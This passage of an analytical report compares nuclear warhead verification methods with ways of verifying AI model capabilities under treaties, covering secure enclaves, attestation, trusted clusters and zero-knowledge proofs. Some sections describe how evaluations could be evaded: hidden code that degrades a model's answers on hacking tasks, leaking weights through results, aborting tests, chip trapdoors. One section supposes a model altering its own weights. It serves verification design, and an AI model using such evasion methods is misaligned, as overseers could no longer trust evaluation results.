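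The matching item gave a flat picture, but its noise still contained some information about the secret object. The team predicted an average variance of 2,964, which is 2 × 1,191 plus about 582, the average count through the secret object. The 582 was included because the team had measured the reference only briefly when calculating the preloads. One inspection with seven tubes would reveal very little about this count, though many inspections might reveal more. Philippe and colleagues say the host can make this contribution as small as it likes by measuring the reference for longer beforehand.

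The experiment is better evidence for the physics than for the protocol's resistance to cheating. The same team prepared the preloads and the fakes, and it used one orientation and one neutron energy. The objects contained no nuclear material, so the test could not show whether the method would detect a swap of one kind of plutonium for another.

### Telling isotopes apart

Neutrons of 14 MeV pass through different isotopes of heavy elements in much the same way. Hecla and Danagoulian (2017), in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, object that a host could therefore replace a warhead's plutonium core (the pit) with one of depleted uranium or reactor-grade plutonium and keep the weapons-grade plutonium.

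The Princeton group's answer is to add a second neutron beam of about 300 keV. The tubes don't detect neutrons below 500 keV, so most of the bubbles come from neutrons released when the object's atoms split, and plutonium-239 splits much more readily at about 300 keV than plutonium-240. In Glaser and Goldston's simulations of plutonium balls eight centimetres across, the method distinguished one with 93.7 per cent plutonium-239 from one with 81.2 per cent.

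Scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) chose isotope-specific effects from the start. Kemp, Danagoulian, Macdonald and Vavrek published the first version in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016). It uses nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which a nucleus absorbs and re-emits gamma rays at exact energies that differ for each isotope.

The inspectors shine a broad gamma-ray beam through the warhead, which removes some of the rays at its isotopes' energies. The remaining rays strike a foil containing the same isotopes, and shielded detectors measure only the foil's glow. The host makes the foil and keeps its thickness secret. If a warhead lets through half the rays at some energy and the foil sends back 10 per cent of what reaches it, the signal is 5 per cent of the beam. A thicker warhead that lets through a quarter, with a foil that sends back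 20 per cent, gives the same signal. The inspectors measure a trusted warhead and the tested one with the same foil, then compare the signals.

Simulations of a Soviet warhead suggested that a pair of 21-second measurements could expose standard types of fake. Kemp announced "the first unspoofable warhead verification system for disarmament treaties", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, then tested the technique with real materials. They represented the warhead with about three millimetres of depleted uranium between sheets of plastic. The fake contained lead instead of uranium, and its mass per unit area matched to within 1 per cent, so an ordinary radiograph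 would probably have missed the difference.

Three comparisons of uranium with lead gave differences of 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7 standard deviations, and a fake with only half of its uranium replaced gave 4.6. When the team measured a genuine item again the next day, it differed from its earlier reading by 1.7, mostly because the beam had changed. An alarm threshold of three standard deviations would have sorted all of these correctly, but the threshold of five that Vavrek and colleagues suggest for avoiding false alarms would have passed the half-lead fake.

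Each object took about an hour, and a real warhead is much thicker. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated plant costing about $5 million, with 200 times the beam current and ten times as many detectors, would need 15 to 20 minutes per angle for one uranium design and about five hours for their hardest plutonium design.

The foil also hides less than a preload does. Inspectors see a full spectrum, and an isotope produces several peaks, each of which responds differently to the thickness of the warhead and the foil, so an inspector might have enough equations to solve for both. Vavrek and colleagues say that their method is not zero-knowledge. They propose that the host put extra plates of warhead material in the beam, so that an inspector who solves the equations learns only an upper limit on what the warhead contains. They left the plates out of their experiment to get a stronger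 signal.

### Slow neutrons

Hecla and Danagoulian wanted to combine the isotope sensitivity of the gamma-ray method with the flat image of the Princeton method. They use slow neutrons with energies of 1 to 10 electronvolts, which plutonium isotopes absorb strongly at particular energies. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so a neutron's arrival time gives its energy.

The host hides the pit's shape by making a mask that complements it, much as the preloaded bubbles complement a radiograph. For a hollow sphere with outer radius r₀ and inner radius r₁, the thickness of the mask at a distance y from the centre line is

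D − 2(√(r₀² − y²) − √(r₁² − y²))

The subtracted part is the thickness of the pit's walls along that line, so every neutron crosses a total thickness D. (Where y is larger than r₁, the beam misses the hollow and the last square root is omitted.) The host hides the isotopes by adding a slab whose composition the inspectors do not know.

In one calculated example, five centimetres of pit and mask with 93.5 per cent plutonium-239, followed by a two-centimetre slab with 40.6 per cent, average 78.4 per cent. Five centimetres at 70.6 per cent followed by a two-centimetre slab at 98 per cent have the same average and give the same spectrum.

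In simulation, 100,000 neutrons were enough to distinguish a weapons-grade pit from a reactor-grade one with very high confidence. A research reactor could supply that many in about a tenth of a second, and a small accelerator in about twelve seconds. The method reveals some information about isotopes, although Hecla and Danagoulian describe it as revealing none about isotopes or shape. In their example, the inspector learns that the pit is between 70 and 93 per cent plutonium-239. The host can widen the range with a thicker or lower-grade slab, but the inspector still learns a range.

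Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, state that their experiment is not a zero-knowledge proof. They used a simple filter of unknown thickness in place of the shaped mask. They had no plutonium, so they used molybdenum to represent plutonium-239 and tungsten to represent plutonium-240. The genuine object was a cylinder three centimetres long, with 27 millimetres of molybdenum and three of tungsten. Each measurement took about five minutes.

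Cylinders with 50 and 90 per cent tungsten failed at once. A box with the same layers as the genuine cylinder passed when the beam went straight along its axis, because the neutrons crossed the same thickness of each metal, but it failed when the team turned it by 45 and 90 degrees. Cylinders identical to the genuine one passed at all three angles. The host has to supply a new filter for each angle, or the inspector could compare the angles and work out the shape. Turning an object about its centre would not distinguish hollow spheres with walls of equal thickness but different radii, so Engel and Danagoulian say the inspector should also shift the object sideways.

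The inspector can deduce the combined mass of the pit and the filter. But a filter with 1.8 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium is calculated to leave the pit's possible mass anywhere from zero to well above the amount needed for a chain reaction.

Slow neutrons cannot easily get through high explosives. Engel and Danagoulian estimate that the explosive in one Soviet design would cut the beam about a thousandfold, so they measure only the bare pit. The host therefore has to take the warhead apart before the test, and the inspectors must be sure that nobody swaps the pit in the process.

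Both of these slow-neutron methods depend on recording a full spectrum, so the inspector would have to trust digital electronics. Kowitt and colleagues replaced these electronics with a circuit of about 500 large, ordinary parts and no digital chips. A capacitor charges at a steady rate after each pulse of neutrons, so its voltage serves as a clock. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive within an agreed time window and shows the total on a row of lights. Only 15 of the parts carry the raw signal.

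Kowitt and colleagues tested their design using only two windows, with plates of highly enriched uranium as the reference and depleted uranium as the fake. Repeated measurements of the enriched plates agreed, and the depleted plates gave a different result. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness hid the composition. They acknowledge that someone could still tamper with a simple circuit, and that they have not dealt with the detector, the power supply or the neutron generator.

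### Punched cards

From a flat picture, the inspector learns that two objects match, but nothing about what they are. In 2020, Glaser and colleagues proposed physical public templates, which are punched cards and masks that let the host disclose a little about the reference item. For instance, a host might expose a band containing a uranium-235 peak to show that the template did not come from an empty container.

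The demonstration device was Princeton's Information Barrier Experimental II, built on the same 1970s processor that Kütt and Glaser used. Unlike the bubble method, this system records the secret, so the host has to protect the cards and the inspector has to trust the machine that punches them. It is also not fully zero-knowledge by design, because every mask reveals some information.

### What a mismatch reveals

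The bubble method hides the secret only if the preload and the measurement add up to the expected total. If the neutron generator failed before the measurement began, the tube in the earlier example would show only its preload of 3,800, and the inspector could subtract that from 5,000 to get the secret 1,200. Doing the same for every tube would reveal the warhead's radiograph. This risk helps deter cheating, but a faulty generator could also expose an honest host's secret.

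Small errors reveal the secret more slowly. If the generator delivered 5 per cent too few neutrons, the tube would average 4,940 instead of 5,000. That shortfall of 60 is too small to detect in one measurement, which has a standard deviation of 71. After a hundred measurements with the same error, the inspector would know the average shortfall to within about seven and could estimate T at roughly 1,200, give or take 140. Marleau and colleagues warn that information can accumulate this way, especially if inspectors keep the tubes or records.

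Poor alignment has a similar effect. If the warhead sits slightly to one side of where the host expected, the tubes along each internal edge show too many bubbles on one side and too few on the other, so the picture outlines the parts. Hecla and Danagoulian note that surveyors can align objects to about a hundredth of a millimetre, so they expect differences between individual warheads to be the greater problem, but information about those differences is classified. The bubbles could also leak information if they changed with age, because an inspector could then tell the preloaded bubbles from the new ones.

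The same weakness makes it hard to show that the equipment works. An inspector would want to see the system reject something, since a machine that always produced a flat picture would be worthless. But testing an object with a known T would reveal the tube's preload, and so would leaving the beam empty, which would produce 3,800 plus 5,000 bubbles.

One remedy is to shuffle the tubes before anyone reads their counts. The inspector could still see that some counts were wrong, but not which part of the picture they came from. Marleau and colleagues think this might solve most of the problem, though they caution that the spread of the counts may be sensitive.

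Glaser and Goldston suggest letting the host check the tubes before the inspector sees them. The inspector first photographs the tubes without looking at them and leaves the film undeveloped. The host then checks the tubes in private and releases them if they contain no secrets, and the inspector compares them with the developed film to confirm that nobody has altered them. This protects an honest host from accidentally revealing a secret. But a host who sees that a fake has failed can refuse to release the tubes, and the inspector can't tell whether a refusal is honest. Marleau and colleagues argue that letting the host withhold results would weaken the advantage the inspector gains from choosing at random.

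### The reference warhead

Zero-knowledge methods still need a golden warhead as a reference, because ten empty containers would match one another. Marleau and colleagues add that the bubble method needs the golden warhead at every inspection, whereas TRIS needs only a stored template. The two sides would therefore have to guard a real warhead for as long as the treaty lasted. The panel asked whether a protocol could instead compare today's item with the reference as it was years earlier, and left the question for further research.

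Matching could also show only that two AI models are the same, not that either completes fewer than twenty of the hundred break-in tasks, which is the question facing states A and B.

Digital zero-knowledge proofs can check numerical limits of this kind, and they can also cover claims about AI models. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* describes a working prototype that uses such proofs to track declared warheads and check treaty compliance without disclosing operational data. These proofs show that the declared records follow the rules, but a host could still record a dummy as a warhead, so inspectors would also have to measure the object.

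## Testing an AI model inside a secure enclave

Digital zero-knowledge proofs about AI models are orders of magnitude slower than protection built into hardware, according to *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). The trials between testers and AI developers have instead used secure enclaves, which are protected parts of a computer whose contents stay hidden even from the people who run the machine. A secure enclave is the closest working equivalent of an information barrier for AI. Both sides put their secrets into the enclave, it runs a test they have approved, and only the agreed output comes out.

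Without an enclave, one side usually has to expose its secrets. Bucknall and colleagues describe the normal arrangement, in which testers send their questions over the internet to a model on the developer's computers, so the developer can see every question. Some developers promise certain customers to keep no records, but testers can't check this. For that reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles for AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. Testers also have little power to negotiate better terms, because the tests are voluntary for developers.

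Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as information too, which suggests a way to reduce the overlap between what each side hides and what the other needs. If State A can be sure that B's software cannot copy the weights, it has less need to read the hundred break-in tasks. B does not need the weights if it can be sure that they produced the answers. An enclave is meant to provide both assurances, though A can't use it to check whether the hidden tasks were of the agreed difficulty.

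A neutral third party could also see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this requires no new technology, but A and B would have to find someone they both trusted with the weights and the tasks.

### How an enclave proves what it is running

Trask and colleagues explain the mechanism in their account of the Google trial. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The chip signs with this key, much as TRIS signs its templates. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. The protection fails if the secret numbers leak or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign its certificates.

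The chip protects the data with a separate, temporary key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. It uses this key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so somebody who took out the memory modules and read them would find only scrambled data. Newer graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in an AI model, also have enclave features, and they encrypt the data they exchange with the main processor.

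The enclave also has to show both sides what software it is running, which it does using hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the string completely. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, up to the program that runs the test. The chip then signs these hashes, producing a signed statement called an attestation.

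The host and the inspector each examine the attestation on their own computers before they send anything. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks:

1. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer.
2. The hashes must match those of the software that the checker has approved.
3. The attestation must include a random number that the checker has just supplied. Otherwise somebody could replay an old attestation from a time when the machine was running the right software.

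The attestation in the Google trial also included a public key that the enclave had created when it started. Each side used that key to set up its encrypted connection, so the connection had to end inside the enclave that side had checked.

A matching hash shows that the enclave is running a particular program, but not what the program does. To establish that, someone has to read the source code, rebuild the program from it and get a bit-for-bit identical file. Trask and colleagues want every layer to be reproducible this way, except the chip maker's secret code at the bottom. Either side can rebuild the program itself or leave that to someone it trusts, and one honest rebuilder who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

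Nobody must be able to interfere with the software after it has been checked, either. If an enclave allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the program after both sides had checked the hash. An enclave's operating system therefore has keyboard, screen and remote login access disabled, and its programs can send out only what the two sides have allowed.

Attestation avoids a persistent problem with warhead barriers, where whoever examines the equipment last has a chance to tamper with it. A host and an inspector can check the same enclave at the same time from different cities, without touching it. But both have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because nobody can look inside a modern chip and confirm what it does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that they also have to trust the cloud company running the computer to protect it from physical attack.

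### Hiding the code as well as the data

Trask and colleagues explain joint secret calculation with the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program that takes in two balances, reports who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program to see what it will do with their balances, check the attestation, send in the balances and read the answer.

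In an AI test, parts of the programs are secret too. The host's code for running the model reveals the model's architecture, and the inspector's code may reveal the inspector's elicitation methods. Neither side wants to approve a program it cannot read, because hidden code might send that side's secrets out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues propose a solution that relies on secret programs consisting mostly of calls to ordinary public functions. A language model's code may be secret, but it uses public functions such as one that adds two tables of numbers, which cannot send data anywhere. The two sides agree on an allow-list of such functions. Each side then submits its code with the secret parts blacked out, and a tool called syft-restrict confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on the list. B could hide how it combined the functions, but not a command that opens a network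 connection, because no such command would be on the list.

The allow-list controls where data can go, but hidden code that complies with it can still be written to cheat. State A could add a few hidden lines that check the model's internal numbers for signs of a hacking task and, if there are any, replace the model's best answer with a worse one. Those lines would need only ordinary arithmetic, so every function they use could be on the list. B's hidden code could copy parts of the weights into the test results, so the parties also need limits on what the results may contain.

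### Five questions for GPT-2

An early version of this procedure had its first trial between organisations in 2024. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working with other people's private data, ran it with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. Anthropic and the institute used public stand-ins for their secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU, so neither Anthropic nor the institute owned the machine.

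Each side also uploaded a mock version of its secret, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used the mocks to write the test program and submitted it with rules for how and when it could use the real items. Staff on both sides read and approved the code. Then the real model and questions went into the enclave, the researcher received the results, and the enclave shut down without keeping anything.

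*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that running the evaluation took under two hours. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues give a more exact and much shorter time of 28 minutes and 3 seconds for agreeing on the test and running it, with everyone on the same call. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the files, run the test and return the results. People spent the other 27 minutes or so writing, reading and approving.

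The 27 minutes are probably a poor guide to how long a real inspection would take, because the program was simple and nothing was at stake. Much like the cobalt-60 in the Torland exercises, GPT-2 let people practise a procedure without risking a secret. The trial also left some information exposed, since the researcher could see the model's architecture and, according to Beers and Toner, Anthropic could see the institute's test code. Bucknall and colleagues add that the trial covered only benchmarking, which means running a fixed set of questions and scoring the answers.

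### Releasing a single score

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, built a prototype that is closer to a warhead barrier because it releases only one overall result. The host sends in an encrypted model, and the inspector sends in encrypted questions and the program that scores the answers. The enclave runs the test, signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring program, and publishes the statement in a public log. Anyone can see what score that model got on that test without seeing the model or the test.

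The team tried it on a version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, with 500 questions from each of three public benchmarks. Their enclave had no GPU and little memory, so they had to compress the model. The table compares the enclave with two ways of running the model without one. Speed and cost are based on tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, and accuracy is on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

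| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model in an enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Compressed model on similar processors, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Uncompressed model on a GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave made the model only about 10 per cent slower, but it doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU.

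The loss of accuracy would matter more under a cap. The prototype can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two are equally capable. If compression lowered the score of State A's model in the same proportion as in the table, a model able to complete 22 of the hundred break-in tasks would complete about 19 and pass. The error would favour the host, so B would have to insist on testing the full model.

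### Gemini and the unseen questions

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a trial with real secrets on both sides, which Isaac, Messing and Lum describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model whose weights Google keeps private. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, tested it first, with questions from AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which came from a reserve and covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own private questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

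The machine was in Google's cloud and had an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU, both with enclave protection. OpenMined's software, PySyft, handled the uploads and approvals. Trask and colleagues set out seven steps:

1. The host gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The inspector gathers its questions and test code. They confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it one special power, which is to switch the enclave off.
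3. Each side requests the attestation and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model and the questions. This step is optional.
5. Each side uploads its secrets and its code, blacking out parts of the code if necessary.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, along with confirmation that the hidden parts call only functions on the allow-list, and approves it.
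7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one side or both, as they have agreed.

If a treaty let State A switch off the enclave, A could stop a test that it expected to fail and blame a technical fault. The parties would need to agree beforehand on how to treat an interrupted test, just as they would for a host's refusal to release a bubble detector in a warhead inspection.

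The questions in this trial tested whether the model would give harmful answers, not what it can do. To find out whether A's model can complete more than twenty break-in tasks, B would have to run a version without safety training and give it hacking tools and computers to attack. All of that would have to go inside the enclave or connect to it safely, which is much harder than putting in a list of questions.

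Trask and colleagues do not publish the scores or say how many questions the testers asked. The trial is therefore evidence that two organisations can complete the procedure with real secrets, but it provides little evidence about how safe the model is.

### How far the testers had to trust Google

Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave's protection holds unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together to break it. The cloud provider in 2024 was Microsoft, which was not a party to the test, but in 2026 it was Google, from which AVERI wanted to hide its questions. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge required more trust in Google.

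The software had two further gaps. The first was that Google runs Gemini with some functions of its own that are not in any open library. Replacing them would have taken too much engineering for the project, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code and the allow-list could not cover all of it. The team told AVERI, which accepted the setup. The second was that nobody outside Google can rebuild a particular version of the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build uses a private signing key. However, the operating system's source code is open, Google publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process.

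AVERI had good reasons to accept these terms. Google had volunteered for the test and wanted people to believe the result, so stealing the questions would have undermined that goal. State A, by contrast, would be trying to keep a model, and it could use the same gaps to hide code that copied State B's tasks or lowered the model's score.

Trask and colleagues also suggest that enclaves could help in tests of very advanced models. They speculate that if a model tried to change its own weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt at once. That seems optimistic, because the enclave they describe hashes its software as it loads, and their own example of the remote login shows that a program can change after the two sides have checked the hash. To catch a misbehaving model, an enclave would have to keep checking while the test ran.

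### What came out of the enclave

In this trial, the enclave released the model's answers rather than only a yes or no, and AVERI's staff decrypted and judged them. This did Google little harm, because the public could already use Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and read its answers. Letting B read the answers of an unreleased model would harm A much more, since a record of a successful break-in could teach B new methods of attack.

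Google saw neither the questions nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. This protected the testers but left Google unable to check their judgement. If AVERI had reported that the model gave instructions for a weapon, Google would have had no transcript to dispute it with. The hosts in the British and American exercise of 2010 to 2011 wanted a say in equipment checks for a similar reason.

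An automatic scoring program inside the enclave, like the one in the Cambridge prototype, would reduce both problems. Only a score would come out, and both sides could approve the program beforehand. This would work well for break-in tasks, where the program can check whether the model obtained a hidden password. Deciding whether an answer about explosives is dangerous takes more judgement, so the program would sometimes be wrong, and nobody could see why.

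### Speed and paperwork

Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia, put the computing overhead of an enclave at less than 5 per cent. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclaves, report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* on tests by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a much larger model with about 744 billion weights, across eight GPUs, and the enclave made it 6.7 per cent slower in ordinary use.

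The extra computing time rose to 33 per cent when Pour Demain attached tools that record what happens inside the model. Normally the main processor records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce a token, then has the GPU replay them with a single command. The tools do not work during a replay, so the processor had to send every instruction separately over the encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect better tools to recover some of the loss. Their company sells the service, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but even a third more computing time would be a small burden for a treaty inspection.

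Trask and colleagues say that the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. Participants in the 2024 trial had already asked for something as simple as the padlock that a web browser shows for a secure connection. That would suit companies that test models routinely, but rival states would be unwise to rely on it, because whoever writes the software that displays the padlock could make it appear falsely.

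The United States government has begun to support this research. The National Institute of Standards and Technology announced in March 2026 that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had signed a research agreement with OpenMined (*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). They will use OpenMined's software to study how to test AI systems when the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential, including for national security. The results will inform voluntary standards. The announcement does not mention any company that has agreed to a test.

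The partners in all these trials trusted chips designed by American companies, which a rival of the United States might refuse to do.

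## Trusted chips and cryptography between rival states

In the Google trial, Trask and colleagues assumed that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would not work together to break the enclave. That is reasonable between companies, because a manufacturer or cloud provider caught stealing a customer's data would lose many other customers. But a government can order both companies to help it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider a state that gets its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users to collude against an inspector. They point out that this rules out many of the usual assurances, which depend on trusting some of these companies.

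### Who makes the chip and who holds the machine

Suppose State A, whose model is being tested, controls both the chip manufacturer and the machine. A could tell the manufacturer to sign an attestation for a machine that is not an enclave. State B would find the signature valid and send in its hundred break-in tasks, which A could then read. A could also report any score it liked.

Splitting the roles, so that B's manufacturer makes the chip and A keeps the machine, doesn't protect them. As rivals they will not collude, but each could break the enclave alone. A has the machine in its own building, and people with physical access to the hardware have already defeated the enclaves in current chips. B could have its manufacturer build in a trapdoor that hides pieces of A's weights in the test results. Reversing the roles doesn't help, because B could then attack the machine to get the weights,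 and A's manufacturer could have built the chip to lower the score.

Each state might have its own chip to offer. Baker and colleagues list Huawei alongside Nvidia and Google among the companies that have built or announced enclave features for AI chips. But each state would have good reason to refuse the other's chip.

Baker and colleagues conclude that relying on a chip's own security features raises "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". They think these features are unlikely to be robust in current chips or the next generation. Manufacturers often favour speed over security and rarely ask leading outside experts to attack their products, and hardware flaws usually cannot be fixed once a chip is made. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's enclaves and related features. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia did not design its enclaves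 to withstand advanced physical attacks, but they do not know how hard it would be for a state to defeat one.

Baker and colleagues want to monitor the chips in every large data centre, and they estimate that replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Testing a single model takes far fewer chips. Pour Demain ran a model with about 744 billion weights on eight, which would cost $240,000 at the same price. A and B could afford to guard those chips closely and destroy them afterwards.

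### An enclosure that erases its secrets

As one possible fix, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip, its memory and a second chip called a guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt it and sign statements about what the AI chip has done. The whole design would be public. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, a separate mechanism wipes the secrets on both chips, including the key used to sign the statements. It could also blow microscopic fuses to make the AI chip useless.

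The nearest equivalent in warhead inspection, a tamper-indicating enclosure, is useful only if an inspector comes back and notices the damage. The guarded chip would react without an inspector, much as TRIS loses its signing key when the power goes off. But a false alarm would end the test, and a host whose model was failing could set off the alarm on purpose.

The guarantee processor also reduces the need to trust the AI chip's manufacturer. A trapdoor that leaked weights would have to get them past a processor whose design both sides had read. But a trapdoor that changed the model's answers could still work.

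According to the proposal, there is reason for optimism that some version is feasible, but early ones may have to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a wider group of hardware methods.

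### Chips that both sides have checked

A and B could also agree on one simple, open design, watch it being made in the factory, and take apart a random sample, as MacArthur and colleagues proposed for warhead detectors. Modern chips are much harder to take apart than detectors. Technicians strip the chip one layer at a time, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and work out the circuit from the pictures. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer. Modern chips have up to a hundred layers, so checking a single design this way could use up a hundred chips, or about $3 million at $30,000 each.

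The inspectors would then have to confirm that the pictures match the published design and that the design contains no trapdoor. Baker and colleagues list matching the pictures to the design as an open research problem. The manufacturer would also have to show the chip's design to a rival state.

Kütt and Glaser avoided this problem in their warhead detector by using a 1970s processor, the 6502. A chip that old is too slow to run an AI model. A model with seven billion weights does roughly seven billion multiplications to produce one token. The 6502 has no multiplication instruction, so each multiplication takes about a hundred steps. At a million steps a second, one token would take about eight days. Imitating a modern AI chip on trusted hardware would also be impractical. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that it would be about 10,000 times slower. Older or simpler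 chips could still guard an AI chip, as the guarantee processor does.

Another option is to run the same test on chips from different suppliers and compare the scores. American and Chinese manufacturers would be unlikely to plant the same trapdoor, so if one chip altered its score, the two scores would probably differ. This protects the accuracy of the result but not the secrets, because each extra chip holds another copy of the weights and the tasks, and a leak from any chip would expose them.

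### A building that both sides guard

Baker and colleagues also describe a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both states secure. B would supply, guard and operate the computers. A would control the space around them, blocking wires and radio signals, checking people for storage devices as they left, and ensuring that the screens showed only permitted information. The American and British teams built something similar for warheads at Burghfield in 2011, with a monitored room inside another room.

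This arrangement tolerates untrustworthy chips better than the others do. Even if B's computers were full of trapdoors, A would lose little as long as only the agreed result left the building. If each weight of a 744-billion-weight model took up one byte, a one-kilobyte result could hold only about a billionth of the weights. But a kilobyte is enough for a short description of a training method, so A would want the result to be a plain yes or no.

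After the test, the computers would hold both sides' secrets, so neither state could let the other take them home. The simplest solution is to destroy them while both sides watch. B would have less need than a warhead inspector to examine the equipment afterwards, because it supplied the computers.

The building's location still matters, because A could cut the power or send in soldiers if it were in A's territory. A neutral country would reduce that risk, but A would have to send its most valuable file abroad. Either side could also bribe the other's staff, although Baker and colleagues point out that a developer already runs that risk in its own data centres. Scher and Thiergart note that such a building would let inspectors do more than question the model. They could also give it extra training or examine its internal workings, for example. Scher and Thiergart say that work on such sites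 has to start early.

### Proving a result without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof would not require A or B to trust any chip. Proofs about AI models work as follows:

1. A publishes a commitment to its model, a short fingerprint calculated from the weights that ties A to that exact model without revealing it.
2. B sends A the tasks.
3. A runs the model and calculates a proof that the committed weights produced these replies.
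4. B checks the proof against the commitment, without needing the weights.

B can write its own program for the last step, so it does not have to rely on A's equipment. The proof could also cover the scoring, in which case B would learn only whether the model had completed more than twenty tasks.

These proofs have recently come to need much less computation. The table shows three systems. The zkLLM measurement comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the second system and gives details of the third, FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026. FlashProve's overhead comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

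| System | Weights in the model | Cost of the proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run of the model | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens; 41 to 50 times as long as running the model | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion | 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model | Yes |

A Sable proof takes 398 seconds and covers up to 16,384 tokens. If each break-in task in a treaty test took 10,000 tokens, one proof per task would be enough, and a single GPU could prove all hundred tasks in about eleven hours. But Sable would not suit State A, because each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights.

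FlashProve hides the weights and was tested on a model closer in size to the most advanced ones, some of which have more than a trillion weights. The test model, Meta's open Llama 4 Maverick, has 401 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion of them for each token. By default, a FlashProve proof covers just one token of the reply. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a follow-up for commercial services, needs about 32 bytes of storage per weight, or 64 in one version. For a trillion weights, that is 32 to 64 terabytes, which a state could easily afford. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

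The proofs apply to a slightly altered model. AI chips round their calculations in ways that can vary from run to run, but a proof needs exact whole numbers, so engineers first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. In 86.3 per cent of cases, Sable's version of its 32-billion-weight model picked the same next token as the original. On two other models, the converted versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. A gap that size could still matter for a model close to the limit.

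The larger problem is that A has to see the tasks to run its model on them. The commitment stops A from changing the model after reading them, just as the host in the bubble-detector protocol has to prepare its detectors before the inspector chooses. But A can train its next model on the same tasks, so B can use them only once. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) compares this to college entrance exams. The organisers of the SAT tested 1.8 million American students in 2017 with only seven versions, because everyone who sat a given version did so on the same day. States could likewise commit to their models and run them all on the same test on the same day. B would still have to write new tasks every time and would reveal its prompts to A.

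### Two millionaires without an enclave

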